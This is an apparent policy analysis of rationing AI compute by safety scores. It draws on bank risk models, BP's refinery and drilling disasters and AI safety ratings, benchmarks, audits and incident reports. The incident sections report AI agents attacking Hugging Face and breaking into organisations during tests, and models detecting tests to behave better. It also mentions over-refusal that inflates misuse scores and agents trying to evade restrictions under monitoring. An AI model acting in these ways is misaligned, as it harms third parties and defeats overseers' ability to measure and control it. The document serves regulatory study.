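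The prospect of a lawsuit would also change how assessors worked. CMS lost the UnitedHealthcare case because its caller left the script. The safest course in court is to write every test in advance and follow it exactly, but a developer can train a model to pass a test like that. An assessor who follows up on odd answers does better safety work, but the regulator may find the result harder to defend in court. The regulator could write guidelines that expressly allow such follow-up, as long as assessors record their reasons.

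If the law instead barred lawsuits, as it does for hospitals, the regulator could act quickly and use more judgement. But a developer whose score a hostile official had lowered from 0.9 to 0.8 could not challenge the decision outside the agency. The chip-export rules included a similar bar, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order to stop any model. A US law probably couldn't block constitutional claims, and a company that has lost the use of its own chips has a stronger constitutional claim than a hospital that has lost 1 per cent of a government payment.

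Lawmakers could let courts review the scoring method once, before the regulator first uses it, and send disputes over individual scores to an independent panel with a few weeks to decide. The UnitedHealthcare case took less than eight weeks from filing to judgment, so courts can rule quickly when the question is narrow.

CMS publishes its ratings more than a year before it pays the bonuses that depend on them, so the judges in the SCAN and Elevance cases could correct the ratings before any bonuses were paid. By contrast, when the EU's highest court struck down the correction factor for free emission allowances, companies kept the allowances they had already received. A compute regulator that waited a year between scoring developers and dividing the cap would give the courts time to correct its mistakes, but it would reward developers for the safety of models they might no longer be using.

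## Bank risk models and refinery injury rates

Hospitals supply much of the data behind their Medicare scores, but CMS does the calculation. Since 2007 many large banks have calculated their own risk scores. A lower score lets a bank lend more with the same capital, which gives it a reason to nudge the score down without committing outright fraud. Oil companies had a different problem, because even accurate injury counts could be a very poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

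### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Regulators make it fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, agrees common standards that its members write into their own rules. For a single loan the basic requirement is:

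capital = loan × risk weight × 8 per cent

Under the committee's 1988 rules, every loan to an ordinary company had a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed €8 of capital for a €100 loan. The next version, Basel II, kept a similar "standard approach" for most banks but let approved banks set the weights with their own models. The main input is the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to repay within a year. The risk weight rises steeply with this probability at first and then more slowly.

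For a typical borrower with an estimated default probability of 0.38 per cent, the bank needs €5.19 of capital per €100 lent. At an estimate of 0.49 per cent, it would need €5.85. With €100 million of capital, a bank could lend such borrowers about €1.93 billion on the first estimate and €1.71 billion on the second. A lower measured risk therefore works much like a larger compute allowance, except that banks don't share a fixed pool.

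To win approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model suited the job. It then had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match the losses. This design combined a pass-fail test for the model with a weighted reward for the scores it produced.

### What happened to German loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank reported estimates for loans in both approved and unapproved portfolios, but its capital requirements depended on those estimates only for the approved ones.

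| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not yet affect the capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at companies that had one loan in each group, from two different banks. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default, but the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other bank's.

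Banks shaded most where it saved them most. The next table divides the model-based loans into four equal groups by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

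Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower in the same year. Each extra percentage point on a bank's capital ratio was associated with an estimate about 2 per cent higher.

Outright manipulation seems unlikely. When supervisors moved a portfolio to the new approach, the estimates for existing loans did not change significantly, and a sudden drop would have attracted attention. The gap came mainly from new loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks stopped entering bad news into their models when it depended on judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers. Banks seem to have known about the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, 8.8 per cent against 7.9. The researchers had to infer these rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The higher rates are evidence against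 an innocent explanation they also consider, in which the bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the customer.

The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent compared with the others. Their lending grew most to companies with low predicted risk, as the regulators had intended, but those were the companies whose risk they understated most. Only large banks could afford the models, so the reform moved business from small banks to large ones. A compute rule that let developers score themselves with their own testing teams could favour the largest developers in the same way.

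Supervisors had approved all these models. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, each with too few defaults to prove a bias, and they couldn't see the interest rates.

### Trading losses and a penalty that comes later

Banks also use models to report their trading risk as value at risk, an amount that a day's losses should exceed on only one trading day in 100. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports honestly and accurately should average 0.63 breaches a quarter, however risky its trading.

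Banks had an acceptable-looking average of 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, but the average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Violent market moves explain some of the rise during the crisis, so the researchers removed that effect by comparing banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. After a typical fall in a bank's equity (one standard deviation), the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the 0.54 average.

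The penalty for breaches was weak and late. Regulators multiplied a ten-day version of the figure by 3 to set the capital requirement, and raised the multiplier in steps to at most 4 if a bank had too many breaches in a year. Suppose a bank's true daily figure is $50 million, which means a requirement of about $474 million. If it reports $40 million, it needs only $379 million. Even if the multiplier later rose to 4, the requirement would be $506 million, $32 million more than if the bank had reported honestly. A bank in trouble would accept that later increase to hold less capital now, although supervisors could also withdraw approval of its model.

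The multiplier started to rise at the fifth breach. Banks just past that cut-off had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Once a bank's multiplier had gone up, the bank had less reason to be careful. A bank with a bad model would also keep having breaches, but Begley and colleagues doubt that model quality changes abruptly at the fifth breach.

Shading would have a different effect under a compute cap. If A, B and C all overstated their scores by 10%, their allowances under the weighted formula would not change. If only C did so, reporting 0.55 instead of 0.50, it would gain 1.4 units from the others. The German evidence suggests that the developer shortest of compute would be the most tempted to overstate its score. Under a threshold of 0.5, a developer with a true score of 0.46 could pass by overstating it by 10% and receive a full allowance.

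### The output floor

Under a reform the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank may still use its own models, but its total capital requirement can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard calculation would give. If the standard figure is €80 million and the models produce €50 million, the bank needs €58 million.

The German figures give a rough idea of how much the floor would have helped. On the unsecured part of the model-based loans, banks needed €45.6 billion of capital by their own estimates and would have needed €80.3 billion using actual default rates. A flat 8 per cent would have required almost the same amount, €80.2 billion. The floor would have required about €58 billion, closing just over a third of the gap.

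The floor also weakens the reward for real improvement. If the bank in the first example made safer loans and its modelled capital requirement fell to €45 million, it would still need €58 million. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a news report on the committee's monitoring, the floor was on course to bind almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6 per cent at the end of 2021.

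The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, though not yet at full force, because the agreed timetable phases it in over five years. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of them have adopted the whole package or soon will. The trading rules are the slowest part. Eurofi (2026) reports that they took effect in Switzerland in 2025 and will start in the EU and the UK in 2027. The UK postponed its whole package to January 2027 to see what the United States would do, according to JD Supra.

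American regulators proposed their version in March 2026. According to Mondaq, it would abolish banks' own models for lending risk but keep them for trading, without the floor. This is stricter than the Basel standard on loans and looser on trading, where Begley's team found banks understating risk. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that it also had no deadline. Almost nine years after the committee agreed on the repair, one of the largest banking systems had not adopted it.

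### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol when they overfilled a tall tower, partly because an instrument showed the liquid level falling while it was rising. Hot liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

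The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. American companies report this rate as the number of injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In 2004 the rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, even though three workers died there that year.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that relying on the injury rate had given managers a false picture of the danger. Most recorded injuries come from falls, cuts and strains, which gloves and handrails can prevent, while explosions come from neglected instruments, bad procedures and old equipment. A company can cut its maintenance budget for years before anyone is hurt. The investigators found eight serious releases of flammable material from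 the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, but releases that injured nobody did not affect the injury rate.

The refinery's bonus scheme also gave managers a reason to focus on the wrong safety measure. Cutting costs typically counted for half of the award and safety for a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate.

BP had better information. Two months before the explosion, consultants reported that many workers at the site felt they could die there on any given day. Such surveys are crude, but this one covered the relevant risk.

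At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. In January 2007 the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It recommended a set of measures aimed at that risk and an outside monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years.

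### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

There had been relevant warnings. In March the crew had taken about half an hour to notice fluid entering the same well. The previous December, gas had escaped in similar circumstances on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that Transocean had not passed on the lessons effectively. On the last day a pressure test showed that the well was not sealed, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings.

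In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history. That was the year the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' bonuses, and the company paid about two thirds of that part. One of its two safety measures was the injury rate, which 11 deaths would raise by only 0.06 in a company with 18,000 full-time workers. The other was meant to reflect how serious each incident could have been, and it also looked good. After a public outcry, the senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

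The company had ignored the formula the year before, when its board withheld all executive bonuses after four workers died in separate accidents in 2009. A board with discretion can correct for a bad measure but may choose not to.

An auditor could have caught a bank that left bad news out of its models, or a hospital that coded its own infections as present on admission. But checking every injury record at Texas City might only have confirmed that the injury rate was correct. Better record-keeping doesn't help when a score measures the wrong risk, and it can make managers trust the score more. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks, described earlier, predicts that a larger bonus for a low injury rate would make the problem worse by drawing effort away from maintenance.

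### Why not use a flat rule?

A regulator that distrusts scores and so treats every company alike can end up rewarding risk, as banking shows. Suppose a safe loan earns a bank €1 a year per €100 after its costs and expected losses, and a risky one earns €2. If both need €8 of capital, the safe loan returns 12.5 per cent on that capital and the risky one 25 per cent, so the bank will make risky loans. With the accurate requirements for the safest and riskiest German groups, €6.10 and €14.30, the returns would be about 16 and 14 per cent, and the bank would choose the safe loan. Critics complained that the 1988 rules gave banks an incentive to make risky loans, and that incentive was the main reason for Basel II.

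A pass-fail rule for compute would have the same weakness. Developer B would receive 35 units whether it used them to run a translation service or to train the most dangerous model the threshold allowed, and the dangerous model might be worth more.

The German study doesn't refute this defence. The banks' models were better at identifying which borrowers would default when they were used to set capital requirements, probably because supervisors approved the best models first. The models ranked borrowers fairly well but understated the overall level of risk. Behn and colleagues don't claim that the reform did more harm than good, since it may have steered credit better and some companies could borrow more. They think simpler rules might work better where shading is hard to detect.

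### Which repairs could work for compute

A limit on how far a developer's own score can move its allowance would be easy to adopt for AI compute, because it needs no record of disasters. The regulator would calculate a crude standard score from facts that are hard to dispute, and a developer's own score could exceed it only by a set proportion. Suppose A claims 0.9 and the standard score is 0.6. With the Basel floor's ratio, A could count at most 0.6 ÷ 0.725 = 0.83, and with g = 1 its allowance would fall from 51.8 to 49.7 units. An AI regulator would have to guess the right ratio, whereas the Basel Committee could use decades of loan losses to judge whether 72.5 per cent was sensible. The limit also wouldn't help if the standard score measured the wrong risk.

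Outside checks would partly work for AI developers too. Assessors could confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported, on the model it actually uses. A regulator could also copy the German comparison by looking at two developers' scores for the same AI model when the result affects only one developer's allowance. A consistent gap between their scores would reveal shading before an accident happened.

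Predictions of catastrophic AI risk cannot be checked against outcomes quickly enough to be useful. Bank supervisors have about 250 trading days a year on which to compare a bank's losses with its risk figure, and even that is barely enough. A bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should still has about a 44 per cent chance of staying below five breaches in a year. Ruling out a 1 per cent monthly risk of an AI catastrophe with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 25 years without one, and by then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

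Measures of precursors, the smaller failures that often precede a disaster, fall somewhere in between. In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for refineries and chemical plants that the CSB had asked for after the Texas City refinery explosion. Under the standard, companies count, in descending order of severity, large leaks, smaller leaks, events such as an emergency valve opening, and lapses such as overdue inspections. These counts make sense because engineers know how a leak becomes an explosion and have seen it happen many times.

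An assessor could count similar events in AI before any catastrophe happens, for example how often a model tries to get round a restriction during a test. But without catastrophes to compare the counts with, nobody could say whether ten attempts signal twice the danger of five, and the weighted formula requires that information. A threshold requires less, because the regulator could hold back the next instalment of compute until the developer had explained each serious event and fixed its cause.

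A penalty for each event would give developers a reason to stop looking for events, just as hospitals could improve their scores by scanning fewer patients for blood clots. American aviation regulators deal with this by waiving most penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A compute regulator could likewise penalise developers for hiding events but not for reporting them. It would then learn about risk from the reports but could not use them in the score.

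## What can be measured about an AI developer's safety

Without past AI catastrophes to learn from, a regulator judging developers today would have to rely on their documents and procedures, their models' test results, the resources they devote to safety and the incidents they have had. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, borrows two standards from the social sciences for judging such evidence. A measure is valid if it reflects what the assessor wants to know, and reliable if it gives consistent results. The injury rate at Texas City may have been reliable, but it was not a valid measure of explosion risk.

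### Documents and procedures

The best-known grades for AI developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, which appeared in July, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release, how it protects whistleblowers, and whether its published safety plan sets measurable limits. Most of the evidence was public, and the rest came from a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered.

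Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in up to six areas, depending on each expert's knowledge. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and averaged the six areas. It rounds down when converting the result back to a letter.

| Company | Score | Grade | Points short of the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
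| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. If four experts graded each area, one expert raising OpenAI's grade by one step in one area would have added just over 0.01 to its score, so two such changes would have kept it at C+. The scores also work poorly as ratios, since few people would claim that Anthropic is eight times as safe as Mistral.

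Outsiders cannot tell how far the experts agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The experts also decided how much each heading counted within an area, which the institute admits makes grades less consistent. Ratings by other groups are only a partial check, because the institute takes some of its headings and evidence from two of them, SaferAI and AILabWatch. The pool of assessors is also small. Robert Trager, one of the seven experts, co-wrote the subsidy model described earlier and the main proposal for auditing AI companies.

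The method is cheap and fairly quick. The institute sent out its survey on 20 April, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published in July, without needing access to any company's offices. But the companies control most of the evidence. The institute has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and it can't grade how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

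A developer can earn some of the credit by writing or signing something. The institute gives credit for answering its survey, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute lists its progress as a more detailed safety framework and rewards for finding flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. A good policy team could write a better framework in a month without any change to the developer's models.

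The experts can use their judgement, which limits this kind of gaming. They marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause, and the institute reports that the leaders of three companies make reassuring public statements that don't match how their companies behave. A fixed checklist might have missed both points. But a regulator that took compute away from a company 0.02 points short of a grade would find the experts' judgement hard to defend in court.

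Someone also has to decide what safety includes. The index covers watermarks, privacy and military contracts as well as catastrophic risk, and the experts criticised Anthropic for its military work. A government that rationed compute by these grades would have to decide whether selling to its own armed forces should count against a developer. The institute has also taken a position in the debate over AI development. As Gan notes, it asked AI companies in 2023 to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months.

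### Test results on models

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that an assessor gives a model and scores, usually with software. Any assessor with access to the model can run one cheaply and should get nearly the same result as other assessors, so benchmarks are the most reliable of the four kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses four collections of benchmarks, including one from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

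In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at that center, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score per model, then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. For around half of the benchmarks, the two rankings matched closely. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

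Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for the danger that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Under a weighted rule, the correlation between safety scores and capability would give more compute to whoever had the most capable model. Suppose a benchmark gives every model 0.2 points plus half of its capability score, and A's model has a capability score of 0.9 and B's has 0.7. If the two companies had done the same safety work, A would still score 0.65 and B 0.55. With g = 1, A would get 18 per cent more compute than B for each unit of base share.

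The regulator could subtract the score predicted by a model's capability from its actual score, which would bring both companies to zero. A developer whose model did better than predicted would have a positive score, but one whose model did worse would have a negative score, which the weighted formula can't use. The regulator would have to add a constant to make every score positive, and the size of that constant would determine how much compute a point was worth.

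Benchmarks that track capability can still be informative about safety, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for someone asking about medicines. But a company would have built the better model anyway, so rewarding it for doing so would not add any safety.

Some of the same researchers published a benchmark called MASK in 2025 that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. So researchers can build safety tests that don't reward size, though each one covers a narrow kind of behaviour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a growing number of safety benchmarks but uneven progress, with safety work falling behind the pace of companies' AI releases.

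A developer can raise a model's safety score by preparing it for a known test. It can also make the model refuse anything that sounds suspicious, which improves its score for resisting misuse but makes it less useful to legitimate users. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to prepare for the test but doesn't prevent excessive refusals. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

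Assessors can test a company's safeguards as well as its models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had one staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The tester found several new weaknesses. Such a test reflects the real risk more closely than a benchmark does, and three weeks of one person's time is not expensive. But the number of weaknesses found depends heavily on who is looking and for how long, so it would be a poor basis for comparing two companies. The findings are more useful as a list of things to fix before the company receives its next instalment of compute.

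### Compute spent on safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures that developers could publish, including how they divide their compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety meant alignment (making models pursue the goals that people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that the share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the estimate is conservative.

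Unlike a safety grade, the share of compute used for safety has a true zero, so one company's share can meaningfully be called twice another's. Computers log how much each job uses, so usage is easy to measure. Deciding what each job was for is harder. Anthropic's 6 per cent figure relies on best-effort labels, and two auditors with the same logs could reach different totals.

Suppose a regulator used this share as the safety score, and A, B and C all reported 6 per cent. With equal scores, A would get its base share of 40 units. If A then reclassified another 6 per cent of its research compute as safety work, its score would double and its allowance would rise to about 57 units, even though it was running the same jobs. A strict rule for dual-use work limits such relabelling, but the company still applies the labels. The AI Futures Project's minimum for published safety research avoids the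 problem by counting only work that rivals can use.

A company could also time its safety jobs to fall in the week that the regulator measures, or run more of them than it needs. Even if it does neither, its safety may rise less than its measured safety compute does. In Gan's model, doubling the share of compute used for safety from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth. That figure is an assumption rather than a finding, but diminishing returns are plausible. With g = 1, the weighted formula would double the compute per unit of base share for the same change.

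A developer's promise to spend compute on safety is weaker evidence than logs of the compute it used. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be spent over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team leading that research less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised compute. If auditors had checked a required minimum share for safety every month, they would at least have found the shortfall in time to act on it.

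### Incidents

Developers reported a good deal about their own failures in 2026. In July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were not properly isolated from the internet. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and released the first six, according to The Indian Express.

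To turn such reports into a score, a regulator must first decide what to count. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or as 700. Even after a company discloses an incident, people can disagree about what happened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a dispute over how Anthropic had described its agents' incidents to Congress.

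The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. In August Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by its research agents before the agents carried them out, and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. Infobae reports that a separate system, which reviews some of the records afterwards, flags one or two cases in every 1,000, a rate roughly 50 to 100 times higher, though the two systems look at different things. If Anthropic made its monitors less sensitive, both rates would fall even if its agents behaved no better.

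Scoring incidents would probably discourage disclosure. Suppose the regulator took 0.01 off a developer's score for every published report. Six reports would lower B's score from 0.60 to 0.54, and with g = 1 it would lose 2.2 units of compute. If B thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught hiding them, the penalty would have to be more than 22 units to make disclosure worthwhile, and B's whole allowance is only about 30. With an even chance of being caught, a penalty of a little over 4 units would be enough. Moderate penalties are therefore enough only if somebody outside the company is likely to notice the incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

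A safer approach would be to judge what a company does after an incident. The Future of Life Institute has a heading for how companies responded to serious harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Whether a report arrived on time has a clear answer. But the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so most of the events that developers disclosed in 2026 might not have qualified on that ground. A company could also meet every deadline and still describe an incident in the most flattering way.

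### What an auditor can vouch for

All four kinds of evidence are more credible if someone independent has checked them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions. At the top level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

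Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach level 2 soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and depend less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently rule out the kind of selective reporting that the German banks seem to have practised.

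The level describes the audit rather than the developer, so a level 2 audit could find that a company was dangerous, and a level 1 audit could approve a company because the auditors had missed something. A regulator that gave more compute for a higher level would reward openness, which might be worthwhile but is different from safety. The levels would work better as an entry condition. For example, a developer could be denied any allowance until it had passed a level 1 audit, with level 2 required of the largest developers.

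Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and AI companies. They propose a public body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies. An audit's findings would lapse automatically when something important changed, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they would benefit if governments required audits, but they also know the practical difficulties.

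State laws have begun to address outside assessment of AI developers. SB 53 requires California's largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire any. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which provides for outside audits. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts the relevant parts of both laws and of New York's RAISE Act as background to the evidence, not as grading criteria.

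Laws like these let developers set much of the standard themselves. If an auditor checks a company against its own framework, a company that promised little will pass more easily than one that promised a lot. This is a realistic concern, because four of the leading companies have weakened earlier promises. A compute regulator would need to set at least some of the requirements itself, or a developer could secure its allowance by rewriting its framework.

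### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

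UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish freely. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the report appeared. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks.

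Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that this comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. The volume of decisions to review supports his argument. If each of the six reviewed 100 agent decisions every working day, they would cover about 13,000 a month, fewer than the 21,000 or so that Anthropic's monitors blocked in August alone. They would have to review samples chosen with Anthropic's own tools.

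Money is less of a problem than it was for the EU's energy auditors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but that they give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. The article also covers a separate METR project, which shows what outsiders can learn with good access. From August to October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and it published its findings in November.

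METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of test results gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which was lower because it left out unreleased models. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Scripps News reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

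The review took 11 weeks, and Anthropic kept building models throughout. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. A safety score that took that long to produce could be out of date by the time a regulator used it.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The embedded evaluators work under different rules, but the conflict between checking and secrecy would be worse under a weighted rule, because B and C would want to see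 the evidence behind A's score and A would have good reasons not to show it to them. A judge could review the evidence in private, but B and C would then have to argue their case without knowing what it contained.

### A yes or no, a few grades or a number

METR's findings also show how hard a yes-or-no question can be to answer. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report and the policy, that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If a law had set a threshold at 1.8 times the earlier pace, the company would have been below it by its own earlier figure and above it by the newer one. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that companies' safety levels were open-ended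 and that the companies had not properly justified the numbers in their thresholds.

Yes-or-no questions work much better when they are about facts that an outsider can check. The table gives a judgement of how well each kind of evidence could support the three forms of finding today.

| Evidence | Yes or no | A few grades | A continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and procedures | Yes, for example whether outsiders tested a model before release | Yes, from a panel that gives its reasons | No, because the gaps between scores mean little |
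| Test results | Yes, for a specific danger or safeguard | Possibly, after adjusting for capability | Not yet |
| Compute spent on safety | Yes, as a minimum share, if auditors check the labels | Weakly | It has a real zero but measures effort |
| Incidents | Yes, for reporting on time and fixing the cause | Possibly, for the quality of the response | No, because it would reward companies for not looking |

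A regulator could therefore run a pass-fail rule now if it required things like an outside audit, timely incident reports and a working monitoring system. It couldn't yet establish that a developer was safe enough. A developer might meet every requirement and still build something dangerous, although outsiders would have a better chance of noticing.

Developers can be graded on safety when the differences between them are large. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored above 2, Meta scored 1.32, and the other five scored below 0.9. But a cap on frontier compute would matter most to the top three, whose scores are within 0.65 points of each other.

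The running example shows why a few grades might be preferable to exact scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.05, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that two developers differ only if their scores are at least about 0.14 apart. A, at 0.9, is clearly ahead of the others, but B at 0.6 and C at 0.5 are too close to tell apart. The weighted formula with g = 1 would still give B a fifth more compute than C for each unit of base share. If the regulator put B and C in the same grade and counted both as 0.55, the allowances would be 52.2, 27.9 and 19.9 units, close to the 51.8, 30.2 and 18.0 under exact scores.

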